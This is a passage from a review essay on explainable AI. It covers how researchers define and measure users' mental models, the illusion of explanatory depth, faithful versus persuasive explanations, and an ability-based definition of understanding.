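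This vagueness affects how researchers read the evidence. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) cites Kulesza and colleagues' internet radio study as showing that teaching people how the recommender worked made them more satisfied with its output. But satisfaction was not significantly associated with having the lesson or with a high final score, and its association with a rise in score only approached significance. "Better mental model" could refer to any of these three things, and readers who don't check which one is meant will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

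### Knowing where a system fails

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) defines a user's mental model as their understanding of an AI's strengths, weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. This definition leaves out the system's inner workings. The paper draws on earlier work that includes a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people decided whether objects were defective after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants earned money for correct decisions and paid steep penalties for wrong ones, so they had a financial reason to learn when to overrule the AI.

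Han and colleagues wanted a similar test for translation, where an output can be partly wrong and still good enough. They gave 45 people 16 passages that software had translated from spoken French into English. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine's version or request a professional one. A separate program then used the finished passage to answer a reading question. It always answered correctly from a professional translation, but the machine's errors misled it on 11 of the 16 passages. When it answered correctly, the participant earned:

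```
reward  =  12 × (1 − sentences retranslated ÷ sentences in the passage)
```

Participants lost 6 points if they missed the error that misled the program. In a four-sentence passage with one serious error, replacing only the bad sentence earned 9 points, and also replacing a good one earned 6.

On average, participants' rewards and accuracy rose over time. People with only basic French did not learn much, and tended to request more retranslations to avoid the penalty. Fifteen people saw a transcript of what the software had heard, which seemed to improve their mental models. Another fifteen saw likely errors highlighted, which made them more accurate, but they came to rely on the highlighting and learned less about the software.

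This score measures more than a mental model. Fluent French speakers did well from the start, presumably because they could tell that a translation was wrong, and Han and colleagues accept that these speakers may not have needed to develop much of a mental model. Most of the bad translations were about sport and most of the good ones about science, but participants found topic-related errors the hardest to detect. They relied mainly on visible signs such as incomplete sentences. They therefore seem to have learned to recognise bad translations more than to predict where the software would fail.

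Other researchers study how users picture the system working. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) reports on 16 people who did four search tasks with AI tools of varying transparency. Most participants' mental models were too abstract to help them explain individual searches.

People can have one kind of knowledge without the other, just as they can predict a decision without knowing its cause. An explanation of the software could therefore improve one kind without improving the other.

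Supporters of the concept can reply that a broad term does no harm if each study narrows it. A sports doctor, for example, can use the word "fitness" by specifying whether a test measures endurance or strength. This is a good reply, but it changes the definition of explanation, because "an explanation improves the explainee's mental model" is too vague to test until someone lists the questions that the mental model should help the explainee answer. Merry and colleagues' definition partly addresses this by including a purpose.

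### Why nobody can simply read off a mental model

Even with a precise definition, mental models are hard to measure. People are poor at describing their own, and Rouse and Morris cite air traffic controllers who had difficulty putting their "picture" of the traffic into words. In Rouse and Morris's own research, people who ran a simulated industrial process gave accounts of what they would do that differed from what they did. Rouse and Morris conclude that such accounts are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

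Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because many faulty mental models could produce the same mistakes. A person with the right mental model may also make a mistake by overlooking something. For example, operators perform better when a display shows where the system is heading. Without the display, they may have had faulty mental models, or they may have had trouble seeing how fast the system was changing. One study that Rouse and Morris cite supports the second explanation. Similarly, someone who wrongly predicts that a lender's model will approve an applicant may understand the model but have missed one of the applicant's debts.

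Measuring a mental model can also change it. Rouse and Morris compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a particle's position more exactly leaves its momentum less certain. They conjecture that the more thoroughly researchers probe a person's current mental model, the more they interfere with how it develops. The comparison is probably too pessimistic. Answering questions does teach people things, as the DARPA researchers noticed, but an experimenter can test one group before an explanation and a different group after it.

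They respond to these limits pragmatically, advising researchers to stop looking for the true mental model and ask instead whether their work helps people design systems and train operators. Yang and colleagues could easily accept this advice, because their definition needs only people's predictions. The advice is more awkward for Schrills and Franke, who want to measure the distance between a user's mental model and the system's workings. If a researcher cannot tell which of several mental models a user has, that distance could have several values.

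Rouse and Morris also warned engineers not to assume that operators see a system as an engineer would. Schulz, in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, extends this warning into an objection to the concept of mental models itself. In Norman's scheme, designers write the conceptual model of the system and researchers write the model of what users think, so experts decide what both models contain. Schulz wants to give equal standing to what the media scholar Taina Bucher calls the "algorithmic imaginary", people's ideas of what algorithms are and should be. These ideas also affect the system. If users believe that rating a video will change their recommendations, they will rate more videos, and the software will learn from the ratings.

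Schulz is right that a comparison with the designer's account will miss much of what users care about. But users' beliefs cannot have equal standing on every question. An applicant who believes that a bank's model ignores postcodes is wrong if the postcode is one of the model's inputs, however reasonable the belief is.

### People who overestimate what they understand

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 on how well people judge their own knowledge. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.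 Finally, they rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding of the objects higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The AI, a set of 100 decision trees, used seven facts about each borrower, and the table shaded each fact according to its SHAP score. Forty people took part with a researcher present and another 107 online. The study required no technical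 background.

As Chromik and colleagues had predicted, people's sense of understanding fell when they had to answer questions about the AI. The researchers suggest two causes. People who know which facts a model uses may think they know how it combines them, much as someone who can name a bicycle's parts may think they could draw a working one. People may also generalize from a few examples. For example, a bad credit record might count heavily against a self-employed borrower and hardly at all against an employee, but a shaded cell shows its effect on only one person.

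A fall in people's ratings does not prove that the first ratings were wrong, because a difficult test can lower anybody's confidence. Comparing ratings with test results gives better evidence. In the preliminary results of *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people who saw Shapley scores thought they knew how to change the AI's decision, but did not. The scores showed which facts mattered, but not how other values would affect the decision. People also overestimated how far they could apply these explanations to other cases.

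*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) separated what an explanation states from what it leaves unspecified. People found explanations easiest to understand when they did well on questions about the stated information and badly on questions about the rest, so ease of understanding went together with reading too much into an explanation. By contrast, in a study cited by *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, showing people a model's workings improved their test results but not their sense of understanding.

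Language models may make the illusion worse. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reports that using ChatGPT magnifies it, as earlier experiments had found for internet searches. This may happen because people mistake what they can easily look up for what they know, a possibility that *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* discusses. This is a problem for Kim and colleagues' proposal that an AI should teach people about itself in conversation, since a pleasant conversation could leave users feeling that they understand an AI they still cannot predict.

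*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people in the original experiments who rated their understanding of a device may have been answering the easier question of whether they knew how to use it. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect it to a phone, not to learn about short-range radio waves. On this kinder interpretation, people know roughly what they need to know but misunderstood the question.

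More importantly, the illusion is an argument against self-ratings rather than mental models, since showing that people overrate their understanding requires some other measure of it. The objection is therefore strongest against results that consist only of ratings, such as the preference for MIND-X's explanations of fake reviews. It is much weaker against the DARPA measures, which assess satisfaction separately from the mental model.

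Overestimating one's own understanding is a bigger problem for Jacovi and colleagues' account than for most, because somebody has to decide when an explainee has examined enough cases. An explainee who already feels well informed will stop early. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests a simple remedy, asking people to explain the system themselves before they decide they have seen enough.

### Explanations that work although they are false

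If an explanation is whatever improves the explainee's understanding, people's reactions decide what counts as an explanation. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warned that researchers who select methods by how people respond to them may build human biases into the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because they do not know what the model did. Their approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought perfect faithfulness was an unrealistic demand and proposed measuring faithfulness by degrees.

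Sarkar (2024) argues that the reasons a language model gives for its output "are not really explanations", because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced it. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" to mark that they come from outside that process, and thinks they can still be valuable for prompting critical thought. Mayne and colleagues' results complicate this a little, since a model's account of itself did help other models predict its answers. But an account can improve predictions without describing the process that produced the answers.

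Some philosophers separate explanation from understanding. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that existing philosophical accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks too. On their view, a set of facts and laws that explains an output does so even when it is too complicated for anyone to follow. They use "interpretation", a word NIST uses differently, for the further step of producing another explanation that is easier to understand.

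This view avoids the problem of false explanations that satisfy people. It also fits the case of the music listeners who received real decision trees but understood little of them, since they had an explanation that nobody had interpreted for them. However, it makes explanation too easy to provide. A bank could send a rejected applicant the billions of numbers in its model, along with the arithmetic, and truthfully claim to have explained the decision.

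Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that because the purpose of explaining a model is to help people understand it, researchers need to know what understanding is before they can choose a method. Páez also argues that nobody can give a strictly true explanation of many trained models, but that a simpler model that approximates the original can still help people understand it. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models that are false in some respects.

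Kieras's starship story, for example, was false but correctly described how the controls depended on one another, which was all the volunteers needed. The pragmatic reply therefore defends false explanations only when their errors concern things the explainee does not rely on. An explanation that blames a rejected applicant's rental history when the program used their postcode does not qualify, because the applicant will rely on the false part.

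Chromik and colleagues, borrowing from earlier work, combine both positions by requiring an explanation to have enough fidelity to the model and to give "insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem".

Even an explanation that meets both requirements can mislead by omission. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. This is true and gives her something to aim for, but the bank deliberately omits that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* likewise warns that counterfactual explanations can manipulate people if they withhold information and divert attention. The faithfulness requirement has to cover whatever matters for the explainee's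 purpose, and the bank should not be the only one to decide what that purpose is.

### Fit with a mental model as a target

Martens and colleagues draw on research on mental models to define a good AI explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model well. They then argue that this makes "good explanation" an ill-defined target, because the fit depends on the recipient, their goal and their situation. Several different explanations of the same decision may also satisfy the same person. Some methods produce unstable explanations as well. For example, a program that estimates SHAP scores by random sampling can list different inputs as important when run twice.

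"Why did the system deny me credit?" is a question about the program, but an applicant may instead be asking "Why am I not creditworthy?", which is a question about their own life. The program may use a fact that correlates with missed payments but does not cause them, so a correct answer to the first question can be a wrong answer to the second.

A target can depend on the recipient and still be well-defined, just as the right shoe size depends on the foot but can be measured. The more serious difficulty is that "fit" could refer to the mental model a person has before the explanation or the one they ought to have after it. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI because the explanation does not conflict with the doctor's mental model, even though the AI's model does. The explanation fits the doctor's existing mental model perfectly. It would rightly be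 judged a poor fit with the mental model the doctor ought to have, but only if someone has already worked out what the doctor ought to understand.

### Abilities instead of mental models

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose specifying what people should understand as a list of things they should be able to do. They object that accounts of understanding based on a person's internal states are hard to test. They want a concept that makes sense across disciplines, covers different needs, allows measurement, and shows how understanding serves goals such as fairness. They illustrate it with software that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April:

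| Ability | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | knowing what an output stands for | the hiring manager sees that April ranks tenth |
| Assessing | judging whether something about the system is inadequate | April judges whether a protected characteristic influenced her rejection |
| Predicting | anticipating what the system will do | a careers consultant expects April to rank highly at a certain company |
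| Intervening | changing the input or the system to reach a goal | April adds information that she knows will raise her rank |
| Explaining | stating the causes of an output or how the parts interact | someone describes how the software's decision tree led to the ranking |
| Designing | specifying a whole system that meets given requirements | a developer builds software that ranks applicants fairly and accurately |

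The later abilities tend to be more demanding, though Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. A person can have a demanding ability without an easier one. For instance, an engineer who can explain a ranking in full may know too little about the job to assess whether the ranking was sensible.

The list of six abilities makes it easier to decide which ones each person needs. April wants to know whether the software treated her fairly, so she needs to assess one decision. An outside auditor must assess the system's decisions as a whole and predict whether they will keep meeting a standard of fairness. If they do not, a developer must be able to intervene. None of these people needs all six abilities, but an explanation that only showed April how to improve her rank would not let her tell whether she had been discriminated against.

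Older research collected by Rouse and Morris supports treating the abilities separately. In several studies, teaching plant operators the theory behind a process did not help them control it and sometimes made them worse at it. Their scores on tests of basic principles did not correlate significantly with how well they ran the plant. In two studies of mathematics teaching, students who learned general principles were better at answering questions about mathematics, while those who learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems. A single score for the quality of someone's mental model would have hidden these differences.

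It is less clear that abilities solve the measurement problem. Testing abilities spares researchers from having to describe something nobody can see, but many tests of mental models already tested abilities. Speith and colleagues cite Tullio and colleagues' interviews about the screens on managers' doors as a test of explaining. Kulesza and colleagues tested intervening, since they used multiple-choice questions about which action would achieve a goal. Designing is so difficult that Speith and colleagues know of no study that has tested it in people.

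Tests of ability have the same problems of interpretation as tests of mental models. People predicted an image classifier's correct answers well without any explanation because they recognised the objects, and the fluent French speakers caught translation errors by ear. Tests of ability therefore need a comparison group too, and their results depend on the choice of cases.

Mental models are hard to do without when judging how an ability will extend to untested cases, as an ability is supposed to do. The user of the faulty alcohol app correctly predicted 95 of 100 results in one town while believing that the app took account of food, when it responded only to drinking speed. The score shows that the user is good at predicting the app in this town. Knowing the user's belief as well lets a researcher identify which five people the user will get wrong, and predict that the user will do badly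 in a town where people drink quickly over dinner.

A successful explanation is therefore better defined by the abilities it should give the explainee, which leaves open how the explainee exercises them. Mental models are still needed to work out why an explanation failed and what to put in the next one. Rouse and Morris cite studies of college students who had learned the correct laws of motion but still believed that a moving object must have a force pushing it along, perhaps because nothing in everyday life contradicted this belief. An examiner can mark these students' answers without knowing about the belief, but a teacher needs to know about it to correct it.
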